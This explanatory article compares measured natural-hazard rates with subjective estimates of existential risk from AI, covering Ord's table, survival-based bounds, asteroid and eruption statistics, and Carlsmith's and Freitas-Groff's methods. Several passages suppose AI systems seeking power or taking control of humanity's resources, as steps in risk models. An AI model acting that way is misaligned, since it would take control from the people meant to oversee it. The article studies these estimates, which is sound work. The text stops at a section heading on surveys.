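# Comparing natural hazard rates with subjective estimates of AI risk

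## What the two kinds of number are and why they are compared

Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival often assign a probability to each threat and compare them. For natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, they can use counts of past events and physics. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no record of world-ending disasters to count, so for AI they rely mostly on expert judgement. AI usually ranks near the top and asteroids near the bottom, but people disagree about how much that gap means.

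The best-known list is the work of the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a table of best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years. By existential catastrophe Ord means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so would a collapse or a dystopia with no way back. Aird (2020), who maintained a public database of such estimates, transcribed the entries, among them these:

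| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Unaligned AI (AI with goals at odds with ours) | 1 in 10 | 10% |
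| All risks together | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the estimated natural risk, and human activity accounts for nearly all of the estimated total risk. The estimated risk from AI is 100,000 times the estimated risk from asteroids and comets.

Ord warned that his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird called even that margin surprisingly confident for such a subject. If that margin is right, though, it barely affects the ranking. With the AI figure cut to a third and the asteroid figure tripled, the AI figure would still be about 11,000 times higher. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord repeated the 1 in 10 for AI and the 1 in 30 for pandemics and judged that none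 of the book's main figures had shifted far.

### Matching the outcomes and the time spans

Some of the contrasts people draw from such tables arise only because the figures are in different units. A comparison is meaningful only if both figures cover the same outcome over the same period.

Writers on the subject use three levels of outcome. Extinction is the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover, and forecasting tournaments often set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of people. An existential catastrophe may not meet that threshold, since a permanent dystopia could qualify as existential without killing that many people.

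Supervolcanoes show how much the comparison depends on the level of harm. In 80,000 Hours' March 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord and the hosts discussed a chance of about 1 in 200 per century of an eruption that pours out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from such an eruption at 1 in 10,000, because humanity would very probably survive it. The 1 in 10 estimate for existential catastrophe from AI is 20 times the estimate for the eruption itself, but 1,000 times the estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by one.

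Careful people sometimes mistake Ord's column for the chance of human extinction. The interviewer introduced it that way, and so did the data scientist Steven Stern when he discussed the AI and asteroid entries in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023). The mistake probably matters more for AI than for asteroids, because Ord's book also describes a slow slide into a future that AI systems control, which people might live to see. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds that Ord never specifies which AI disasters the 1 in 10 covers. It might cover only systems that seize control for their own ends, or it might also cover obedient systems used by a malicious operator.

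Time spans cause trouble of a more mechanical sort. If a hazard has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it strikes at least once in a century is

1 − (1 − *p*)^100

which for very small *p* is close to 100 times *p*. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Beside a 1 in 10 for AI that looks like a gap of 1,400 times. But the AI figure covers a hundred years. Over a century the natural figure becomes about 1 in 140, and the gap shrinks to 14. Even then the two are different sorts of quantity, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. It is no estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. (It also concerns extinction alone.)

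Careless conversion can also produce false agreement. Aird lists a 2016 estimate by Fergus Simpson of 0.2% a year for "global catastrophic risk", a lower bar than Ord's. Converted to about 18% a century, it appears to support Ord's 1 in 6 if the difference in definition is ignored. Aird also lists John Leslie's 30% chance of extinction over five centuries, which is a higher percentage than Ord's total but equals only about 7% per century.

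The formula assumes a constant rate, which is a fair approximation for most natural hazards but a poor one for AI. Ord said in 2020 that the AI catastrophe in question could not really happen in the following year but might well happen within the next hundred. Spreading the 1 in 10 chance evenly over those hundred years would give roughly 1 in 1,000 for each, including years in which Ord thought the catastrophe close to impossible. Ord's figures also allow for people recognizing the danger and acting on it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the total risk would be nearer 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks.

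### Frequencies, credences and reference classes

Suppose the units do match. The numbers may still be of different kinds.

A fair die lands on three about once in every six throws, as anyone can check by throwing it a few thousand times and counting. A probability based on how often a kind of event has occurred is called a frequency. Counting events over time, usually with help from a physical model, gives a frequency-based rate, such as the number of impacts per million years.

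A father might think his daughter has a 70% chance of passing her driving test on Tuesday. That test will happen only once. His 70% is a credence, or subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. He may have good grounds for it, since he has watched her drive from the passenger seat. But the number describes his opinion, and her instructor, who has different information, could reasonably hold a different one.

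An AI risk estimate is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause a stated catastrophe by a stated date. Ord explained his 1 in 10 estimate to 80,000 Hours as the product of two probabilities: about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Splitting the estimate this way makes it easier to argue with, but both inputs are still judgements.

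Weather forecasts fall between the die and the driving test. Stern points out that a forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain tomorrow is hardly asking anyone to imagine many tomorrows. But outsiders can check this kind of credence against a frequency by gathering all the days on which the forecaster said 1 in 6 and seeing whether it rained on about a sixth of them. Human extinction, as Stern says, cannot be repeated, and it would leave nobody to check the estimate.

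Frequencies also have a weakness, because someone must decide which past cases are similar enough to the current one to count. These cases form the reference class, and counting them cannot settle whether it is the right class. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes’s “Weight of Arguments”*, illustrates the problem with an aquarium. If 1.5% of all fish are goldfish, an unseen fish has a 1.5% chance of being one. If the fish is in Tank 7, where 45% are goldfish, the chance is thirty times higher, and it may change again if we learn that the fish is orange. For asteroids, large bodies that have struck the Earth or the Moon are a fairly natural class. For AI, no class is an obvious choice. New technologies have so far caused no human extinctions, which suggests a low base rate. Ord prefers to consider how humans came to control the fate of blackbirds and orangutans,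 which suggests a much higher one.

### The same probability on different evidence

An urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, black and white, but in an undisclosed proportion. The chance of drawing white from the first urn is one half. With no reason to favour either colour, the chance for the second is also one half. Yet most people feel they know something about the first urn that they do not know about the second.

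The economist John Maynard Keynes used a pair of urns like these in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He called the missing quantity the weight of an argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, as distinct from the size of the probability. In his view, new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

If someone draws a ball from each urn and puts it back, and both balls are white, the probability of white on the next draw from the first urn stays at one half, because the draw revealed nothing new about its contents. For the second urn, a person who began by treating every possible mixture as equally likely should now move from one half to about two thirds. The first credence has more resilience, meaning that one should expect new evidence to move it less. The second can become more resilient with more draws. Peden recounts an example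 from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared drawing 2 beans from a bag with drawing 1,000. If half the beans are red in both samples, the best guess about the bag is the same, but one more bean could substantially change the guess based on 2 beans and would hardly change the one based on 1,000.

The comparison suggests that asteroid risk is like the well-sampled bag and AI risk is like the undisclosed urn. But Keynes thought that people can rank the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases, and a crater count and an argument about machine goals have no common unit. Peden, following other philosophers, also rejects the idea that evidence always adds weight. In his example, an urn holds 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue, so the chance of drawing blue is 10%. Someone then mentions that the draw will come from the top layer, where the share of blue is anything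 from 20% to 100%. This information is relevant, but it makes the estimate less precise. New evidence about AI may have the same effect. In 2024, Ord reviewed several years of rapid change and found many developments that were relevant to the risk, but no clear direction for the risk overall.

Evidential quality covers both weight, which is the amount of relevant evidence behind a number, and the reliability of that evidence. Reliability matters because even a sample of a thousand beans would be misleading if a dishonest dealer supplied it.

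### What depends on the comparison

The difference in evidence matters because people use these tables to set priorities. *The Precipice* proposes that when risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total. On Ord's figures, AI would then receive 100,000 times as much as asteroids and comets. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a red-teaming exercise wrote about the chapter on comparing risks, accepts that relative probabilities are a sensible starting point, because all existential catastrophes have a similar downside. But it criticizes the book for doing almost nothing to estimate how tractable each risk is, and doubts that forecasts of unprecedented events deserve the same treatment as forecasts with a clear base rate. The same doubt applies to the book's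 central thesis that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, because that thesis depends on the sizes of the estimates, as Fodor argued in *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020).

The figures also help assess a common defence of building advanced AI, which is that it would help protect humanity from other dangers. On that ground alone, the defence can justify an AI risk no larger than the risk AI would remove. Ord's natural risks total 1 in 10,000 per century, so eliminating all of them would justify an AI risk of at most 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the risk he assigns to AI. The defence therefore has to rely on human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics, whose 1 in 30 risk is itself largely a subjective estimate. A full break-even calculation would need to include how much of each danger AI could remove.

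The objection to the tables is that listing both kinds of number in one column hides a large difference in the quality of the evidence, so readers take a physical measurement and an educated guess for the same sort of fact. Stern comes close to saying this. He accepts that an asteroid estimate can rest on something near a proper frequency calculation, but finds no basis for thinking Ord's values are well calibrated, that is, correct as actual numbers.

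Aird's database gives the charge some support. Its individual estimates of existential risk from AI vary by a factor of a thousand, from Fodor's 0.05% (for one pathway only) to 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. For asteroids, Ord's 1 in a million nearly matches the 1.3 in a million that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. But Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from supervolcanoes at 3 in 10 million, and Ord's estimate is over 300 times higher. Stern also cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike at only about 1 in 300 million. So estimates for natural hazards do not always agree as closely as the charge tends to imply. Even where estimates agree, the agreement is weak evidence because, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

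There are four main answers to the charge. Defenders of a single scale reply that every figure in the table, including the one for asteroids, is a degree of belief, and that a decision-maker needs them all on the same scale. Others would leave AI out of such tables because they think a number with neither a track record nor a tested model behind it seems more authoritative than it is. A third group would replace each number with an interval that is wider where the evidence is weaker. A fourth would grade the evidence beside each entry and then look for robust plans, which work tolerably well under many different assumptions about the risk.

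## How natural hazard rates are worked out, and where judgement enters

Researchers estimate natural extinction risk in two ways. They can use the length of time humanity has already survived, which covers all natural hazards at once, including unknown ones. Or they can take the hazards one at a time and estimate how often each occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone when it does. Both methods require judgement to reach an extinction figure, although much of the estimate comes from counting and physics.

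### What survival so far rules out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that natural extinction has a constant annual rate, *m*, which fits fossil data for many groups of species well. The probability that a species lasts at least *t* years is then

e^(−*mt*)

Since humanity has lasted *t* years, the same expression gives the likelihood of each candidate rate, which is the probability that we would have survived this long if that rate were the true one. If *t* is 200,000 years, roughly the age of the oldest fossils securely identified as modern human, a rate of 1 in a million a year has a likelihood of 0.82, so our survival would be unsurprising. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year has a likelihood of e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million.

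To get an upper bound, one picks a likelihood *L* low enough to count as grounds for rejecting a rate, and solves for the rate:

*m* = ln(1/*L*) / *t*

With *L* at 0.1, ln(10) is 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 gives 1.2 in 100,000 a year. With *L* at one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the bound is 6.9 in 100,000 a year. If the clock starts 2 million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the bound at 0.1 drops to 1.2 in a million a year. (The paper measures each likelihood relative to that of a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year. Survival at that rate is almost certain, so the results are the same.) Converted to centuries, the bounds on natural extinction are as follows:

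| Start of the clock | Years survived | Bound per century, likelihood 0.1 | Bound per century, likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern humans, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.039% | 0.24% |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.012% | 0.069% |

The arithmetic is exact, but the choice of row is a judgement about the reference class. Starting from the origin of *Homo* lowers the upper bound on the rate tenfold, but it also treats the survival of *Homo erectus* as evidence about us. The choice of column is also a judgement. A likelihood of 0.1 means that a species facing a rate equal to the bound would have a 10% chance of lasting this long. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above the bound. Working out that chance would require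 a prior view of which rates are plausible.

A record of survival alone is best fitted by a rate of zero, so a nonzero estimate requires a further assumption. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a rule from the engineering literature on systems that have never failed, which puts the annual probability of failure at 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without one. For 200,000 years this gives about 2 in a million a year, or roughly 1 in 6,000 per century. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, it gives about 4 in 1,000 a year. Much of the difference comes from the lengths of the two records, because a short record cannot support a low estimate even when the true risk is low.

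### Whether survivors are a biased sample

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation. If developing science takes a very long time, every species that can date its own fossils will find that it has a long history, whatever the risk was. A long record might therefore reflect luck rather than low risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by adding a step they call observerhood, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening every year, as if it depended on one lucky mutation. Even if observerhood normally takes vastly longer than humanity has existed, the bound of 6.9 in 100,000 a year rises only to 8.3, and the bound of 1.2 only to 1.9.

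The extinction rate affects when observers appear, as well as whether they appear. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and take a million years on average to produce observers. A few species would still produce them, but almost all of those would do so unusually early, because slower species would usually die out first. A typical observer would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, whereas we look back on 200,000.

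The bound fails if observerhood takes a fixed amount of time and cannot arrive early. If that time is *τ* years, the likelihood becomes e^(−*m*(*t* − *τ*)), and only the years after *τ* count as evidence. With *τ* at 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of survival are informative. At a likelihood of 0.1, those years rule out only rates above about 4.6 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 4.5% per century. The model in which the chance of observerhood rises over time and the model in which observerhood takes several steps both come close to this result when their settings make early arrival almost impossible.

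The paper treats such settings as implausible. On the fixed-time model with an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of our existing is already only about 1 in 500 million. The paper prints 1 in 200 million, but the difference does not affect its argument that anyone who accepts odds like these has no good reason to rule out an equally improbable early start for science. It also cites archaeological evidence that the timing of such steps can vary by more than 100,000 years. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The timing therefore does not look fixed, although art is quite different from fossil dating.

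Other species provide a better check, because their extinction would not have prevented us from being here to observe it. Estimates for mammals reach up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.018% per century. The median lifespan of hominin species, our closest relatives in the fossil record, is about 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in the record, which corresponds to an extinction rate of roughly 0.01% per century. Both rates are well below the 200,000-year bounds.

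### Counting asteroids instead of impacts

The second method needs a rate for each hazard. Small asteroids hit often enough for people to count the impacts. The well-known recent cases are the explosions over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, gives a rate of about one impact per century for objects about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city. Objects a hundred times wider hit so rarely that human history is far too short to give a rate, so astronomers instead count the asteroids that could hit Earth.

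*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes how astronomers estimate the rate of asteroid impacts. They record how often asteroids pass the Earth at various distances and extrapolate down to one Earth radius, which would be a collision. They divide the result by the number of asteroids to get an average impact frequency per object, then multiply that by the estimated number of asteroids of a given size.

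That number is an estimate, because modellers have to correct for the small and dark objects that telescopes miss. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a recent population model, estimates that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 metres. Its predecessor, *NEOMOD 2* (2023), includes a fixed impact probability of 0.0015 per object per million years. Multiplying each population by this probability gives about one impact every 800,000 years for objects over 1 km, or 1 in 8,000 per century, and one every 33,000 years for objects over 140 metres, or 0.3% per century.

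Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, used a simulation to get a higher figure for the 140-metre class. They generated 5 million artificial asteroids with realistic orbits and followed them for 150 years, during which three hit the Earth. That is 4 impacts per billion objects per year. With an estimated 22,800 real objects, the rate is 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or 0.9% per century. Two or four hits instead of three would have given 6 or 12 impacts per 100,000 years.

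Nugent and colleagues also list seven earlier estimates going back to 1941. Including their own, the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 50, but five of the eight fall between 4 and 10 impacts per 100,000 years, including one from 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer asteroids. They infer that the undiscovered asteroids probably resemble the known ones, except possibly those from outside the solar system. Few AI risk estimates could match the stability of these impact estimates over six decades.

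Estimates agree less for the asteroid sizes that matter most for extinction. Willis and colleagues estimate about one impact every 10 million years for objects about 3 km across. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a 1994 estimate of one every 6 million years for objects of at least 5 km. These estimates cannot both be right, because larger asteroids are rarer than smaller ones.

The long-run rate also differs from the chance of an impact this century. Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids over 1 km, and none of the known ones is on course to hit us. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a literature review, reports Ord's estimate that the chance of such an impact in the coming century is now 1 in 120,000, about a fifteenth of the long-run figure above. The estimate is lower because astronomers have learned more about which asteroids pose a threat,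 not because the asteroids have changed.

### Supereruptions and the gaps in their record

Volcanologists have to estimate eruption rates by counting past eruptions, many of which have left no known trace. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) starts with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. It defines a supereruption as one of magnitude 8 or more, which means at least a trillion tonnes of erupted material. Each step on the magnitude scale is a tenfold increase in mass.

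The records had two main faults. Magnitudes clustered at whole numbers, which suggested that people had rounded them, so the team sorted the eruptions into wide bins centred on whole numbers. Older eruptions, especially smaller ones, were also missing. For most sizes, the team judged by eye when the record began to look complete and discarded all earlier data. They defended this choice by arguing that a trained eye is more refined than a statistical test here.

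The team had too few records of the largest eruptions to discard any. The database held only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years. Judging by the trend in smaller eruptions, there should have been about three times as many, so the team suspected that around eight more had not yet been identified. They fitted a smooth curve across all sizes and allowed for missing and misclassified eruptions.

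The result was one supereruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. That is about 0.6% per century, with a range from 0.2% to 1.9%. This ninefold range assumes that the model is right. In particular, smaller eruptions are a guide to supereruptions only if similar mechanisms produce both, as Rougier and colleagues acknowledge. A 2004 study, which used only eruptions of magnitude 8 and above over 36 million years, had put the interval between supereruptions at 45,000 to 714,000 years.

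As a rough check, Baum counts four eruptions at or above the threshold in the past 100,000 years, or one every 25,000 years before any correction for missing eruptions. The newer RAND figure is 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about one eruption every 15,000 years, so the estimate has changed little since 2018.

Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, obtained independent evidence by counting layers of volcanic sulfate in a deep Antarctic ice core. They found 0.78 eruptions of roughly magnitude 7 or more per thousand years, close to the 2018 curve's 0.8. The rate was nearly constant over the whole period, which supports an assumption behind the curve. Their count does not test the rate for magnitude 8, though, because the amount of sulfate in the ice is a poor guide to the mass of an eruption.

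### From an event to an extinction

Everything so far in the hazard-by-hazard method concerns how often something happens. An extinction figure needs one more factor:

chance of extinction = chance of the event × chance that the event kills everyone

We can learn a little about this lethality from humanity's survival. At one supereruption every 17,000 years, humans have lived through about 12 of them in 200,000 years. If each one had a probability *q* of killing everyone, the likelihood of our survival would be about e^(−12*q*), which falls to 0.1 when *q* is about 20%. So a lethality much above 20% looks unlikely, at least for people living as our ancestors did. But we cannot use the survival record to distinguish a lethality of 2% from one of 0.002%, since survival was likely in either case.

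For anything more detailed, researchers rely on case studies and climate models. The best case study is Toba, in Indonesia, the largest known eruption of the past 100,000 years. Some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, and in one set of climate models it cooled the world by 8 to 17°C. In more recent modelling, which Baum reviews, the cooling is less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after the eruption. The largest sulfate layer in the ice core that could belong to Toba is only the 16th largest in 200,000 years, although Wolff and colleagues want to see more cores before drawing conclusions. Because the sulfate causes the cooling, even an accurate count of eruptions by mass would miscount the dangerous ones.

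Asteroid researchers face the same difficulty. A large impact could block sunlight, start fires across continents and poison the soil and water, but Nugent and colleagues note that there is little data with which to check models of these effects. The estimated rate of extinction-level impacts also depends on the size of object chosen as the threshold. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that objects of around 1 km may rarely threaten extinction and that 5 km may be a better threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 km to 5 km lowers the rate by a factor of 12 on the frequencies they cite. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some scholars expect human populations to survive even the impact of an object of about 10 km, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs.

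Dividing an author's estimate of existential risk from a hazard by the chance of the hazard itself gives the lethality the author has in mind. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000. Divided by a 0.6% chance of a supereruption, this implies that a little under 2% of supereruptions would lead to such a catastrophe. His estimate for asteroids and comets is 1 in a million. Divided by the 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact over 1 km, it implies a lethality of about 12%, if we ignore comets and smaller impacts. Both percentages reflect judgement, since neither is based on counts of past events.

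This also helps explain why Pamlin and Armstrong's supervolcano figure was over 300 times lower than Ord's. The longest interval between eruptions in the 2004 study (714,000 years) is only 137 times the shortest in the 2018 one (5,200 years), so eruption rates cannot account for the whole difference. The rest must come from different views about what an eruption would do to humanity, or about what counts as a catastrophe. A natural extinction figure is therefore a measured rate multiplied by a credence, and it is no more reliable than the credence.

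### Prehistoric survival and modern fragility

Baum raises the more basic objection that the survival argument assumes a constant risk. Asteroids and volcanoes have not changed much in 200,000 years, but people now depend on power grids and global supply chains that hunter-gatherers did not have.

Solar storms are the clearest example. By the estimates Baum reviews, a storm as strong as the one in 1859 arrives every 100 to 500 years. For nearly all of human history such storms did people no harm, but today one could knock out power networks and satellites. Nuclear weapons have also made some asteroids more dangerous. Asteroids that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years or decades, and Baum has documented seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when one prompted some kind of military reaction. If a country mistook one for an attack and retaliated, an otherwise harmless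 impact could lead to a global catastrophe. We can't estimate the chance of that from our ancestors' survival, because they lived before nuclear weapons existed.

How much the objection matters depends on the outcome. The bounds concern extinction, and Baum concedes that our long survival makes frequent, unsurvivable natural hazards improbable. To cause extinction today, a supereruption like those that small bands of foragers survived would have to kill about eight billion people across every continent. Some of them still grow their own food, though Baum can imagine a future in which nobody does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restricted their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they calculated how much modern conditions would have to increase a natural risk for it to exceed the bound. For natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, modern conditions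 would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 under their tighter bound.

The objection comes closest to affecting the extinction figure itself in the case of disease. A lethal pathogen could have wiped out an isolated group in prehistory and left no trace, while air travel could now carry the same pathogen everywhere. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that explains how a natural pandemic alone could plausibly cause human extinction.

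The objection has much more force against figures for global catastrophe and for existential catastrophe. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its global form is much younger, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival are little evidence of whether civilisation could collapse. Whether a collapse would count as existential depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. Ord thinks they very probably could, and Baum is less confident. The extinction bound therefore cannot simply be applied to the natural entries in Ord's table. Baum offers no replacement figures and says only that some natural risks may be much larger than others have thought.

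### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have one more source of uncertainty. An argument may conclude that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, but the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) with a standard formula from probability theory. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

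P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The figure that a risk assessment reports is only P(X|A). The overall probability also includes what might happen if the assessment is wrong.

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State, might create a black hole, or a form of matter called strangelets, that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite risk analyses with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument behind the lowest figure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds 1 in 10 million to the risk, which raises the overall probability to about 1 in 8 million, six times the reported figure.

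The cosmic-ray record gives evidence about the safety of colliders that holds up even if the favoured theories of physics are wrong. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years, often at much higher energies than any collider reaches. If such collisions could destroy planets, we should expect to see the results. Physicists have therefore been able to put a frequency-based limit on the risk from a brand-new technology. That limit still depends on whether cosmic-ray collisions are a suitable reference class. Their products tend to fly off at great speed, whereas some of those from a collider might come to rest in the Earth, so physicists had to argue that this difference does not matter.

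Humanity's survival record also limits how much possible errors in the asteroid calculations could add to the estimated risk. Our survival so far makes an extinction risk above about 0.12% per century hard to believe, whether from asteroids or anything else in nature. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculations were badly wrong, that possibility would therefore add roughly 1 in a million per century. This would double an estimate of 1 in a million, but the risk would still be very small.

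AI risk estimates have no comparable check, because nature has not been producing advanced machine intelligence for billions of years while the Earth carried on unharmed. Our own experience with AI is too short to serve as a substitute. Even if the rate of disasters were constant, ten years without one would rule out only rates above 0.23 a year, at which the chance of such a run would be less than 0.1. If the reasoning behind an AI risk estimate of 1 in 10 is unsound, the right figure could also be much lower or much higher.

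The closest natural parallel to AI may be the arrival of our own species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues remark that our lineage probably drove some other hominin species to extinction. But it is hard to estimate a rate from one such lineage, and people disagree about how much AI resembles it.

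## How AI risk estimates are produced, and how far they can be checked

One lineage is too small a sample to estimate a rate from, but a researcher can pool it with other rough parallels to AI. Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. Other people break the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Most published numbers come from asking AI researchers or practised forecasters for their estimates.

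### Borrowing a rate from something similar

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of figures, sorted them into reference classes and turned them into rough chances of extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Lowest and highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, more capable species | Other species it drives extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Human extinctions (none so far) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
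| Consumer products | Serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, including asteroids and supernovae | Estimated odds of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The bottom row treats AI as one more thing people fear could wipe us out, so it uses natural hazard rates as evidence about AI. The top row treats AI as roughly the same threat to humans that humans were to the large animals that vanished soon after we arrived.

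Taking the classes together, Freitas-Groff gives a starting estimate for extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The average is between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the averaging method. The same document gives a higher range, 5% to 60%, for AGI gaining control of the resources now available to humans, which could happen with everyone still alive. Freitas-Groff expects the figure for existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges.

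The row on inventions shows how much depends on choices made before any counting. No invention has caused human extinction, so the record alone suggests a rate of zero, as our survival record does for natural hazards. Freitas-Groff gets a positive number by starting with half an extinction and half a non-extinction already on the books. After *n* harmless inventions the estimate is then

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

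Grouping threatening inventions into about 7 broad categories gives the top of the range, 6.3%, while counting about 81 inventions individually gives the bottom, 0.6%. The history is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from how the inventions are grouped.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what an estimate depends on. A high estimate, for example, depends heavily on the comparison with our own species. Freitas-Groff set the weights partly by intuition and offers the results as a starting point.

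### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 10 by multiplying two probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied a longer series of probabilities and used a nearer date, 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Hadshar, who summarised AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four steps.

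- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

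0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Carlsmith therefore put the chance of a very costly AI disaster by 2070 at about 14%. He originally put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies a chance of about 37% that a very costly disaster would become existential. According to the explanatory page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he later raised the 5% to more than 10%, and reviewers who put different numbers into the same model got different answers.

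Hadshar's table lists the 14% estimate for a trillion dollars of damage beside forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. This is another case of mismatched outcomes, because that much damage need not kill anyone.

Writing out the steps lets critics dispute each one, but it doesn't make the product precise. Raising each of Carlsmith's four inputs by ten percentage points increases the result from 14% to 25%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 6%. That is a fourfold range, and few people could say whether their credence in the third step, for example, is 30%, 40% or 50%.

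Long chains can also bias an estimate upward or downward. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had imagined six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. He probably erred by treating the hurdles as nearly independent, because a candidate who clears several is probably stronger than he looked and more likely to clear the next. The same mistake would make an estimate of AI risk too low, while leaving out ways for people to notice the problem and stop would make it too high.

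### Surveys of AI researchers

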